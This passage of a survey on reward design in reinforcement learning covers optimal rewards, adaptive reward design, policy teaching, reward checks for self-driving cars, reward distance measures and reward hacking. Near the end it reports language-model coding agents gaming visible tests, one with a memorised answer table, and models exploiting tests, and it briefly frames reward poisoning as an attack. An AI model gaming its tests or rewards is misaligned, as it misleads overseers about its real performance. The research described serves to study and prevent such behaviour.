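| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The learner is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. Thirst lowers the reward in that row by 0.04 per step. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, so it adds about 0.4 to the total reward before discounting, slightly less than the 0.51 that the learner gains from one meal when it isn't thirsty.

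Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included a penalty for thirst, and a penalty of 0.04 worked best. Some rewards made avoiding thirst so attractive that the learner drank often and ate too little. A hint based on differences in potential would have been safe at any size, but the candidate rewards could depend only on the current state, not on the change from one state to the next.

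The simplest reward, a positive number for not being hungry and 0 otherwise, did very badly. The researchers suspect that it needed some negative values, which encourage exploration the way a step penalty does.

In another test, the food was in boxes that the learner had to open. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards penalised hunger less when a box was half open (0.01) than at most other times (0.05). The learner therefore practised opening empty boxes and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

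### Learners that plan only a few steps ahead

Given enough time, a Q-learner could learn from the food reward alone that drinking is worthwhile. But more training doesn't help when the limit is built into the learner. Suppose a learner in the corridor knows exactly what each move does but plans only three moves ahead. From cell 3, its plans reach the reward of 10 at the exit. From cells 1 and 2, every reward within its plans is zero, so it chooses at random there no matter how long it trains.

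An expert who knows V* could fix this with a potential. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that designers who don't know the optimal behaviour shouldn't assume that the learner's reward has to match their own goal. A different reward can't improve the results of a learner without limits, which already gets the most out of the task reward, but it may make up some of a limited learner's shortfall. Researchers call finding the best reward for such a learner the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's doctoral thesis (2011).

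In one experiment, Sorg and colleagues used three short dead-end corridors with a worm at the end of one. When the learner eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The task reward is 1 per worm, and the learner may have to plan eight moves ahead to reach it. The researchers added a bonus for each action, equal to a weight times

1 − 1/c,

where c is the number of steps since the learner last took that action in that cell. An action from one step ago earns no bonus, while one from ten steps ago earns 0.9 times the weight. The bonus makes the learner search systematically instead of wandering.

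They then searched for the best weights at each planning depth. The bonus didn't help at depth 0, where the learner acts at random whatever its reward is, or at depth 8 and above, where it already plans perfectly with the task reward. It helped a lot at the depths in between. Sometimes a learner with the bonus did at least as well as one that planned two moves further with only the task reward.

The effect was larger when the learner could plan any number of steps ahead but could not see the worm until reaching it and could not remember which corridors it had checked.

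| Learner | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.0086 |
| Random moves | 6.0 |
| Task reward plus bonus, best weights | 74.5 |
| Reference learner that tracks where it has looked | 115.3 |

With the task reward alone, the learner ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far less often than if it had moved at random. In the best combination, the weight on the bonus was nearly seven times the weight on eating.

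In a third grid, the learner could not tell apart two cells in a dark room. With the task reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Adding a penalty for being in places where its predictions were poor made it take the long way round, and it ate more than six times as often. The reward with this penalty also worked well in another grid, where a fan blew the learner off course, so the researchers hadn't just fitted the weights to one map.

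Sorg and colleagues also tried Acrobot, a standard test in which a learner must swing the tip of a two-part arm above a line. The usual reward is −1 per step until it succeeds. The best reward they found was about h − 0.1 per step, where h is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. Because any height above 0.1 earns a positive reward, a learner that could hold the tip just below the line would earn more by never finishing. The learners they tested still finished faster with this reward than with the usual one, except when their representation of the state was very coarse. A more capable learner might learn to keep the tip below the line instead.

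In all these experiments, people chose what the reward could depend on and used a computer search to set its numerical values. The search needs a simulator and many complete training runs, and a reward fitted to one learner may suit another badly. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) models a designer who sets the learner's limits as well as its reward. The designer gives each of several identical AI agents its own computing budget and its own reward, which represents the instructions in its prompt.

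### Rewriting the reward as the learner improves

A learner's planning depth may never change, but its policy changes throughout training. A penalty for moving left is useful to a learner that goes left half the time and nearly useless to one that has stopped. In each round of EXPADARD, the adaptive method of Devidze and colleagues, the expert designs the most informative reward for the learner's current policy, and the learner then updates its policy with that reward.

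The most direct way to measure informativeness has two levels. At the lower level, the learner updates its policy with a candidate reward. At the upper level, the expert scores the updated policy by the true value of its actions and chooses the reward whose update scores best. The expert has to know the learning algorithm, and running it again for every candidate takes a lot of computation.

Devidze and colleagues avoid this by working out the effect of one small update on a simple learner, one that shifts its probabilities towards actions with higher returns. The result is a score that the expert can calculate from the learner's policy, a target policy and the task reward. In the form they use in practice, which counts only immediate rewards, each state s and action a contributes

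μ_T(s) · μ_L(s) · π(a|s)² · [A(s, a) − Ā(s)] · [R(s, a) − R̄(s)].

μ_T(s) and μ_L(s) measure how often the target policy and the learner visit state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a there. A(s, a) is the true value of taking the action minus the true value of following the target policy. In cell 3 of the corridor, it is 0 for moving right and −1.539 for moving left. R(s, a) is the candidate reward, and Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the averages of A(s, a) and R(s, a) over the learner's current choices. The score is high when actions that are better than the learner's average also earn more than its average reward.

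Suppose the candidate gives +1 for moving right in cell 3 and −1 for moving left, and the learner goes right with probability p. Leaving out the visit terms, cell 3 contributes

2p²(1 − p)² × 1.539 × 2.

This is 0.385 for a learner that goes right half the time. It is only 0.050 for one that goes right 90% of the time, so the expert gains more by concentrating on other cells. It is also 0.050 for a learner that goes right only 10% of the time, even though that learner badly needs correcting, because under this update rule a learner that nearly always makes the same choice changes slowly, whether that choice is good or bad. The score therefore favours states where the reward can change the policy soonest, which may not be where the learner is most wrong. It also ignores states that the target policy never visits.

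Devidze and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the learner reaches the target policy in a number of rounds proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. In the worst case, the learner drops the worst remaining action in each state every round. However, the learner in the proof always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so a fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for every other action would teach it the target policy in one round. The theorem shows that the method reaches the target, but not that adapting the reward makes learning faster.

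The evidence for faster learning comes from experiments on versions of two environments from the EXPRD tests, the four-room grid and the line with a key. The grid was divided into ten blocks to keep the designed reward readable. Each action had the same reward throughout a block, so the reward had 40 numbers. On the line, a small decision tree grouped the states. In both environments, every designed reward had to satisfy the invariance constraints.

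They compared EXPADARD with the task reward, EXPRD's fixed reward, and a reward that met the constraints but was not designed to be informative. A single learner that started with random moves learned fastest with EXPADARD in both tasks. They also tested a group of five learners with different bad habits. In the grid, for example, these learners chose wrong actions half the time at some of the gates between rooms. EXPADARD's advantage was larger for this group, as expected if the advantage came from fitting the reward to each learner.

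The expert has to do far more work than with EXPRD. In the main experiments, the expert redesigned the reward every five episodes, or 40,000 times over 200,000 episodes. Standard solvers handle each redesign efficiently, but a person could not check every reward by hand. In other tests, the expert redesigned the reward every 100 or every 1,000 episodes. The results varied less between runs, and overall performance did not suffer. At the slowest rate, the expert would write only 200 rewards over the same period.

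The expert also has to see the learner's policy. This is easy when the learner is a program that stores its probabilities in a table, but a teacher can only estimate a student's policy from what the student does. Devidze and colleagues did not test the method with estimated policies. They also warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable, and that there is little theory about when this happens. Devidze then turns to EXPLORS, an agent-driven method that doesn't need the expert.

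### When the learner already has a reward

The learners discussed so far had only the rewards a designer gave them. People already have their own preferences, and a program that belongs to someone else may too. An outsider can add rewards to these preferences but can't replace them.

*Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) calls this problem policy teaching. Its example is a child walking home from school who prefers to stop at the park. The parents can offer a treat at home or along the way, and the child then follows the best policy for the combined reward. The parents can't use punishments, so every incentive must be zero or more. The expected total of the incentives, with later ones discounted, must also stay within a budget.

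Suppose going to the park is worth 1.2 to the child and going straight home is worth 0.9. Parents who know this can get the child to come straight home by offering slightly more than 0.3 for it. In general, if the outsider knows the learner's reward and wants a particular policy, a linear program finds the smallest incentives that produce it, as Zhang and Parkes (2008) show in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*.

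The problem is harder when the outsider would accept many policies and wants the best one the budget allows. Zhang and Parkes prove that this is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof uses the knapsack problem. Given 20 items, each with a value and a price, finding the most valuable set within a budget may mean searching about a million combinations. On the computers of the time, their program took about 20 seconds for problems with 16 states and four to seven minutes for problems with 20.

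The outsider usually doesn't know the learner's reward either. When the child goes to the park, the parents learn which option the child prefers, but not by how much. Similarly, a car seller who has correctly worked out what a buyer likes is still unlikely to change the buyer's mind by taking five dollars off the price.

The solution is to make offers and observe the response. If the parents offer 0.2 and the child still goes to the park, the difference must be at least 0.2. If they then offer 0.5 and the child comes home, it is at most 0.5, and they can stop if 0.5 is within their limit. Zhang and Parkes's algorithm does the same for whole policies. It chooses a possible reward that fits everything the learner has done so far, offers the incentives that would work best if that reward were correct, and uses the learner's response to rule out other possibilities. It stops when no remaining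 possibility would allow a clearly better result. In simulated versions of the walk home, the algorithm's best strategy for choosing among possible rewards took fewer than seven rounds on average.

Seven rounds could still take a long time. The method assumes that the learner finds its best policy after every new offer and that the outsider sees the whole policy. It also assumes that the learner's own reward stays the same and that the learner doesn't think about future offers. A child who notices that going to the park leads to a better offer might keep going there to get one.

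Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, relaxed some of these assumptions for the case where the outsider wants one particular policy. They extended the method to outsiders who see or care about only part of the learner's policy, and they analysed learners that act strategically. They also gave an algorithm that, with high probability, needs only logarithmically many rounds, and tested their methods on a simulated advertising network.

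### Ruling out actions

Sometimes the designer mainly wants the learner to avoid certain actions. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues studied this in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022). They start with an existing reward R and a list of allowed, or admissible, actions for each state. The designer looks for a new reward R̂ that minimises

‖R̂ − R‖₂ − λρ.

The first term is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual rewards. ρ is how well the resulting policy does under the original reward, and λ sets its weight. Every policy within a small margin ε of the best under R̂ must use only allowed actions in the states it visits. Unlike the parents in policy teaching, this designer can also lower rewards.

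The solution is simple when actions don't affect what happens next, because the designer can treat each state separately. Suppose walking on the grass earns 10, walking on the path earns 6, and the designer wants the path to earn 1 more than the grass. Raising the path to 11 or lowering the grass to 5 is a change of size 5. Lowering the grass to 7.5 and raising the path to 8.5 is a change of size √(2.5² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.5, the smallest that works.

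In general, the problem is NP-hard. With two allowed actions in each of 20 states, there are about a million admissible policies, and the designer doesn't know which of them requires the smallest change to promote. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when λ is 0, it is NP-hard even to find a change guaranteed to be within a factor of nearly √(|S||A|) of the smallest, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. For 100 state-action pairs, that square root is 10.

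They therefore replace it with a surrogate problem, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and makes it the clear winner. This is still NP-hard, but it is easier to search. Any solution also meets the conditions of the original problem, and the best one is worse than the true optimum by at most

(ε / μ_min) · √(|S||A|),

where μ_min is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in a state it visits. With ε = 0.1, 100 combinations and μ_min = 0.01, the limit is 100. The objective values in their main tests were all below 20, so a limit this large would say very little.

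Their bounds on the total loss are similarly wide. The total loss is the size of the change plus λ times the drop in ρ compared with the best policy overall. If Δ is this drop for the best admissible policy, the total loss is at least (λ + (1 − γ)/2)Δ and at most (λ + 1/μ_min)Δ plus the limit above. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and the same values as before, the bounds are 1.05Δ and 101Δ + 100. They derive another pair of bounds from the value that individual actions lose.

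In practice, the method is a local search that starts with the best admissible policy and calculates the reward change needed to make it optimal. The search then visits the states that the policy reaches, beginning with those where its action loses the most value compared with the best policy overall. In each state, it temporarily bans that action, finds the best remaining policy and calculates its objective value. If that value is better, the search makes the ban permanent and continues from the new policy. It stops when no ban helps, and its result is never worse than the starting point.

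They tested this on three small maps. On the first, the learner had to keep away from a cliff edge. On the second, an attacker might divert one of its moves to a bad state. On the third, the learner earned 10 for each step on the grass, which the designer wanted to protect. The table, where lower numbers are better, compares the search with two simpler methods. One promotes the best admissible policy, and the other promotes the policy whose worst single action loses the least value.

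| Map | Best admissible policy | Smallest worst action | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Diverted moves | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

On the cliff map, the search kept the policy it started with. On the map with diverted moves, it sent the learner to a goal worth 5 instead of one worth 10, because that took a much smaller change to the reward. A designer who cares more about performance could prevent this by raising λ.

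Reward poisoning poses almost the same mathematical problem. An attacker changes a learner's reward so that the learner adopts a policy the attacker has chosen, and keeps the change small to avoid detection. The halfway bonus in the corridor, which made circling worth more than leaving, would work as such an attack.

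## Checking a reward for flaws

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for accidental mistakes in reward functions and applies them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to teach cars to drive. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing any of the last four is a reason to examine it more closely.

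| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| 2. Wrong preference order | People agree that one run is better, but the other has the higher return |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | A gamble that people would refuse has a higher return than playing safe |
| 4. Loopholes | A trained agent behaves badly and earns more by doing so |
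| 5. Missing terms | An outcome that people care about has no effect on the reward |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| 7. Trial-and-error tuning | The designer kept changing the reward until an agent did well |
| 8. Incomplete description | The write-up leaves out the reward, the discount factor, the time step or when a run ends |

An expert can run most of these on paper. The search for loopholes needs a trained agent to watch.

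Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded a way of driving instead of an outcome, and two more were borderline. Cars were rewarded for staying near the centre of the lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight, or penalised for changing lanes. Such rewards and penalties can encourage bad driving. For example, a car penalised for changing lanes has a reason not to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

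Knox and colleagues studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to their authors for missing details. Eight clearly used shaping, but none of those eight separated the shaping hints from the task reward or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. Most also judged their trained cars by some measure other than return, so if a car crashed often, a reader couldn't tell whether it had failed to maximize the reward or had maximized a flawed one. Knox and colleagues advise writing the task reward and the hints as two separate functions and reporting the return under each.

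### A crash against a parked car

People find it hard to score a drive but easy to say which of two is better. In the second check, the expert therefore picks two drives that everyone would rank the same way and calculates their returns.

Suppose the reward for a 10-kilometre trip is +1 per kilometre driven and −4 for a crash. A car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 4 = 1, while a car that never leaves its parking space gets 0. This reward therefore makes driving to a certain crash at the halfway point better than staying parked.

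The weights here are invented, but the mistake is common. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those nine, the crash had the higher return. They did not discount future rewards, because a drive has an end.

### How many crashes the reward allows

Raising the crash penalty to 50 fixes the order, since the crash is now worth 5 − 50 = −45. But real driving is a gamble, and the designer also needs to know how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. A successful trip is worth 10 and a parked car gets 0, so if q is the chance of a crash on each trip, the two options are equal when

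10(1 − q) − 45q = 0, which gives q = 10/55 ≈ 18%.

The reward's indifference point is a crash on 18% of trips. Any car that crashes less often gets a higher return by driving than by parking.

Converting the 18% crash rate into distance allows a comparison with human drivers. At that rate, there are 4.5 complete trips for every trip that ends halfway in a crash, or 50 kilometres per crash. This distance matches the penalty of 50 because the car earns 1 per kilometre and so needs 50 kilometres to make up for a crash. A designer who would accept only one crash per 500,000 kilometres would therefore need a penalty of 500,000.

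Knox and colleagues found the indifference point of the same nine rewards. As a very low bar for safety, they estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes, by taking police-reported collisions for that age group and multiplying the risk by 37. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would score higher by driving than by parking. The teenager's crash rate is a rough estimate, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game and shouldn't have to meet road safety standards.

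A designer might object that a realistic crash penalty would stop the car from learning. If the penalty is 500,000 per crash, a car early in training that crashes every 20 kilometres loses about 25,000 per kilometre. It soon learns, correctly, that its driving is too dangerous, so it stays parked and never gets the practice it needs.

Knox and colleagues reply that leniency belongs in the training method, not in the statement of the task. The designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a low penalty, below 20 for this beginner, and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. They add that no single lenient penalty would suit all of training, because the right amount depends on how well the car currently drives. They report no experiment that tests this proposal.

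### Loopholes

Researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming when an agent scores highly on the written reward in a way its author did not intend. Knox and colleagues think both terms are unfair, since the agent has correctly optimised a faulty reward.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of agents exploiting flaws in their objectives. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it, because flipping is much easier and raises the bottom face to about the same height. To rule this out, the reward would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the bottom face lines up with the top of the blue block.

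Another of their examples combines a loophole with unsafe shaping. In a boat-racing game, the agent got extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, so it went in circles, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

To test whether a reward is to blame for bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a run that contains the behaviour, changing as little as possible to remove it, and comparing the returns of the two runs. If the bad run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. Similar returns may also be a warning. In the Lego case, flipping and stacking earn about the same, so the agent will learn whichever is easier.

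Knox and colleagues saw no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers' rewards. They suspect that the designers had found and removed the worst ones while tuning.

### Four warning signs

A reward without a term for passenger comfort gives a smooth ride and a jerky one the same score. Redundant terms can count the same harm twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair bills, a dented bumper is penalised under both. Deleting either term would leave some harm unpenalised, because collisions also hurt people and rough driving wears out a car even without a collision. Knox and colleagues would split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and damage to the car, then drop the last part because the repair bill already covers it.

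All eight groups of designers who described their process had tuned the reward by trial and error, adjusting its weights or terms until the agent drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may suit only the learning algorithm and length of training used during tuning, and designers often train for longer once they have settled on a reward. If they then compare several algorithms, the one they used for tuning has an unfair advantage. Knox and colleagues accept tuning when a designer adjusts hints that are separate from the task reward, or changes the task reward after watching an agent and realising that the reward measures the wrong thing. They knew of no research on how trial and error affects a reward, but Booth and colleagues later ran a controlled study of it.

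Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a run. Knox and colleagues guess that such gaps correlate with badly designed rewards, and think writing out the details might help designers spot problems.

These checks take judgement and time. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards, but argues that some of the checks are impractical to do by hand. Nobody can check every traffic situation to see whether a reward encourages bad driving, so the review calls for tools that generate critical scenarios automatically.

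### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The usual test of a reward is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. This takes a lot of computation, and the result can mislead, because training may fail even when the reward is good, and the test environment may not expose a bad reward's flaw. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who likes A best, then B, then C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on this reward goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least preferred option.

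Their alternative, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the numbers in two reward functions directly. It has to ignore differences that don't matter, such as potential-based hints and a change of scale. So it first replaces each reward R with a standard version,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. As *STARC* (2023), a later framework for such distances, explains, all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping end up with the same standard version.

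The corridor shows how the hints cancel. Suppose cell 3 has a potential of 2 and the other four cells have 0, so a random cell has an average potential of 0.4. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 earns a hint of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The average hint for a jump to a random cell is 0.9 × 0.4 − 2 = −1.64 from cell 3, 0.36 from cell 2, and −0.04 from a random cell. The standard version of the hint is therefore

1.8 + 0.9 × (−1.64) − 0.36 − 0.9 × (−0.04) = 0.

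Some of these jumps are impossible in the corridor. That is deliberate, because they might be possible wherever the agent ends up working.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a sample of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for rewards that always agree up to scale and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards in a small grid and found a distance of 0.27 between them, although both had the same optimal policy when the floor wasn't slippery. On a slippery floor, only one of the rewards made it best to take a detour away from a cliff. Training an agent on a floor that wasn't slippery would not have revealed this difference.

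The result depends on which moves are in the sample. To show this, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze. It matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage with two learned rewards, one trained on reward labels and the other on preferences between runs. The table shows each reward's distance from the true reward for three samples of moves, and the true return of agents trained on each reward.

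| Reward | Random moves | Expert's moves | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than either learned reward when tested on random moves or an expert's moves, yet agents trained on it did terribly. Only a mixture of the two revealed the problem, because the expert's moves led around the wall and the random ones then strayed from the path. Any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training an agent and watching it, can likewise miss flaws in situations the test doesn't cover.

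Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the damage. If an agent follows the best policy for reward B when reward A is the true one, it loses at most

16K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how badly the sample covers the moves that the two optimal policies make. This limit is loose. For five states and two actions sampled evenly, K can be as high as 50, so with γ = 0.9 even a distance of 0.01 allows a loss of 80 times the reward's size. The experiments are better evidence that the distance is useful.

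The larger difficulty for an expert is that EPIC needs a correct reward to compare with. Outside benchmarks, people seldom have one.

### Scoring a reward against a person's rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which helped people tune Lunar Lander in the study described earlier, needs only rankings of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

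(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

In another driving example, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0, and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. By including gambles among the options, the expert can combine the second and third of the eight checks in a single number.

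Like EPIC, the coefficient is unaffected by positive rescaling and potential-based hints if the runs in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states. Otherwise, a hint can change which run has the higher return.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning, using a smaller version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid. Participants saw a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs, with video clips, and chose which of two rewards would train the better agent. Without the coefficient, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and just over half of them did no better than guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they saw each reward's coefficient, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the rankings. They rated the task as easier with the coefficient and took about half as long on average, but the time difference was not statistically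 significant after correction for multiple tests. It also leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

The "expert" in this study was the task metric, so the ranking contained no mistakes. A real person's rankings would probably help less. Twelve runs gave nearly the same scores as 1,200 in this small grid, but bigger tasks may need many more than twelve. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) used the coefficient to screen rewards for a racing simulator and found that it predicted success reliably only with enough preferences. The full dataset had 400 preferences, but the main experiments collected ten per round for at most four rounds, which was probably too few for the screening to help.

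An expert with enough rankings can also tune the reward automatically. In their Lunar Lander paper, Muslimani and colleagues replace the count of agreements between the reward and the rankings with a smooth approximation, so an algorithm can adjust the reward to increase that agreement. On three standard control tasks, this worked at least as well as the usual way of learning rewards from preferences. But a reward that fits the rankings perfectly can still score runs incorrectly if nobody ranked them.

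### How demanding it is to be unhackable

A proxy is a reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy has a higher return than another under the proxy but a lower return under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, increasing the proxy return can never reduce the true return.

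The paper illustrates this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1 to the owner, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, rewarding each with 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, it isn't safe, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and cleaning the kitchen scores only 1, although the kitchen is worth 3 and the other two rooms 2.5.

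Allowing random behaviour makes even the safe cases hackable. In the earlier example, the owner values all three rooms equally but rewards only cleaning the attic and bedroom. One robot cleans only the kitchen, while another has a 20% chance of cleaning the whole house and otherwise does nothing. The first robot cleans 1 room and the second cleans 0.6 rooms on average, but their proxy rewards are 0 and 0.4, so the second robot gets the higher reward despite cleaning less on average.

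Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward that makes any distinctions between policies can be hacked unless it ranks every pair of policies exactly as the true reward does. This holds over the set of all policies, including random ones, and still holds when only near-optimal or near-deterministic policies are considered.

Potential-based shaping meets this standard, but EXPRD's rewards generally don't. One of them added a penalty of 1.539 for moving left in cell 3 of the corridor. Under the task reward, a learner starting in that cell gets 6.561 if it takes one step left before walking out, but only 5.31 if it walks to cell 5 and steps back twice before leaving. The penalty lowers the first return to 5.02 and leaves the second at 5.31. This reverses their order, so the reward is hackable, even though "always go right" is still optimal.

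Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts even tiny reversals, as well as good policies that the proxy undervalues, which an agent is unlikely to find. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the related point that hackability doesn't indicate whether the resulting policy will do well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the agent with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. It counts a proxy as hackable only if the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy and the proxy's optimal policy does worse than the reference on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict definition. The EXPRD penalty would not count as hackable under it, since no reference policy can do better than the optimal one.

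If an agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, some unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fixes a small gap in the proof of this result and extends the theory to faulty simulators. A simulator with slightly wrong transition probabilities can also reverse the ranking of two policies, even when the reward is right. Over large sets of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable, as they are with proxy rewards. With simulators, even limiting the agent to a finite list does not guarantee that they can be avoided. An expert who tests a reward in simulation therefore relies on two approximations, the reward and the simulator.

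### Do stronger agents exploit rewards more?

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game, then trained agents of different sizes on each. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size.

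In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to let a car from the slip road merge smoothly, while larger ones stopped it from merging at all. Suppose there are 20 cars. If they all drive at 25 to let the car in, the average speed is 25. If that car stands still and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

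A positive correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't guarantee that an expert's reward function is safe from reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found hacking even when the two rewards were strongly correlated across the trained agents' own runs. The exception was the merging task, where the correlation was negative. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one, but every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

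More recent results with language models are less uniform. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming jobs, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, and one did so with a 2,900-line table of memorised answers. The gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models, though never zero, and larger for bigger jobs. In the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

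The two studies' results may differ because their proxies do. In the merging task, the best possible score required bad behaviour, so a better optimiser behaved worse. In SpecBench, a correct program passes both sets of tests, so a more capable agent has less need to cheat. SpecBench's gap is also an imperfect measure of hacking, because a weak model that simply fails to fit the parts together gets the same low hidden score as one that cheats.

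Using a larger model doesn't always prevent reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models in small grid worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety score. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, training raised the visible reward but not the safety score.

Training may affect whether a model exploits tests more than its size does. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two closely related DeepSeek models, one of which had gone through extra reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, reports that the model with the extra training exploited the tests at a rate of 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for the other. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one set of tasks. The survey warns against drawing a general rule about scale from such rates, and recommends checking whether the behaviour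 persists once the loophole is closed.

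## What experts' effort buys in reward quality

When a check reveals a flaw, the expert has to rewrite the reward and test it again. Researchers measure this effort in hours, in the number of rewards the expert tries, or in training runs, which can require the most resources. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025), which trained simulated human arms to point and press buttons, had to trade depth against coverage because each run took so much computation. It began with single reward terms, then combined them, and finally applied the resulting guidelines to two new tasks.

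There are also several measures of reward quality. The most basic is whether the reward encodes the task, meaning that its optimal policy does as well on the task metric as any policy could. Learning can still be slow with a reward that passes this test, so researchers also measure how well a learner performs after a fixed amount of training. They may then change the map or the learning algorithm to see whether the reward still works.

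### Thirty experts with an hour each

Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. They then watched 30 people design one. The participants came from four American research universities, and all had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and the algorithm's settings. Each participant earned $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten.

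The task was a version of the Hungry-Thirsty grid in which each run lasted 200 steps and the task metric was the number of steps without hunger. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. They could not reward the learner for being in a particular place, which ruled out many of the usual mistakes.

The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards each, and 97% of them added hints even though every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone.

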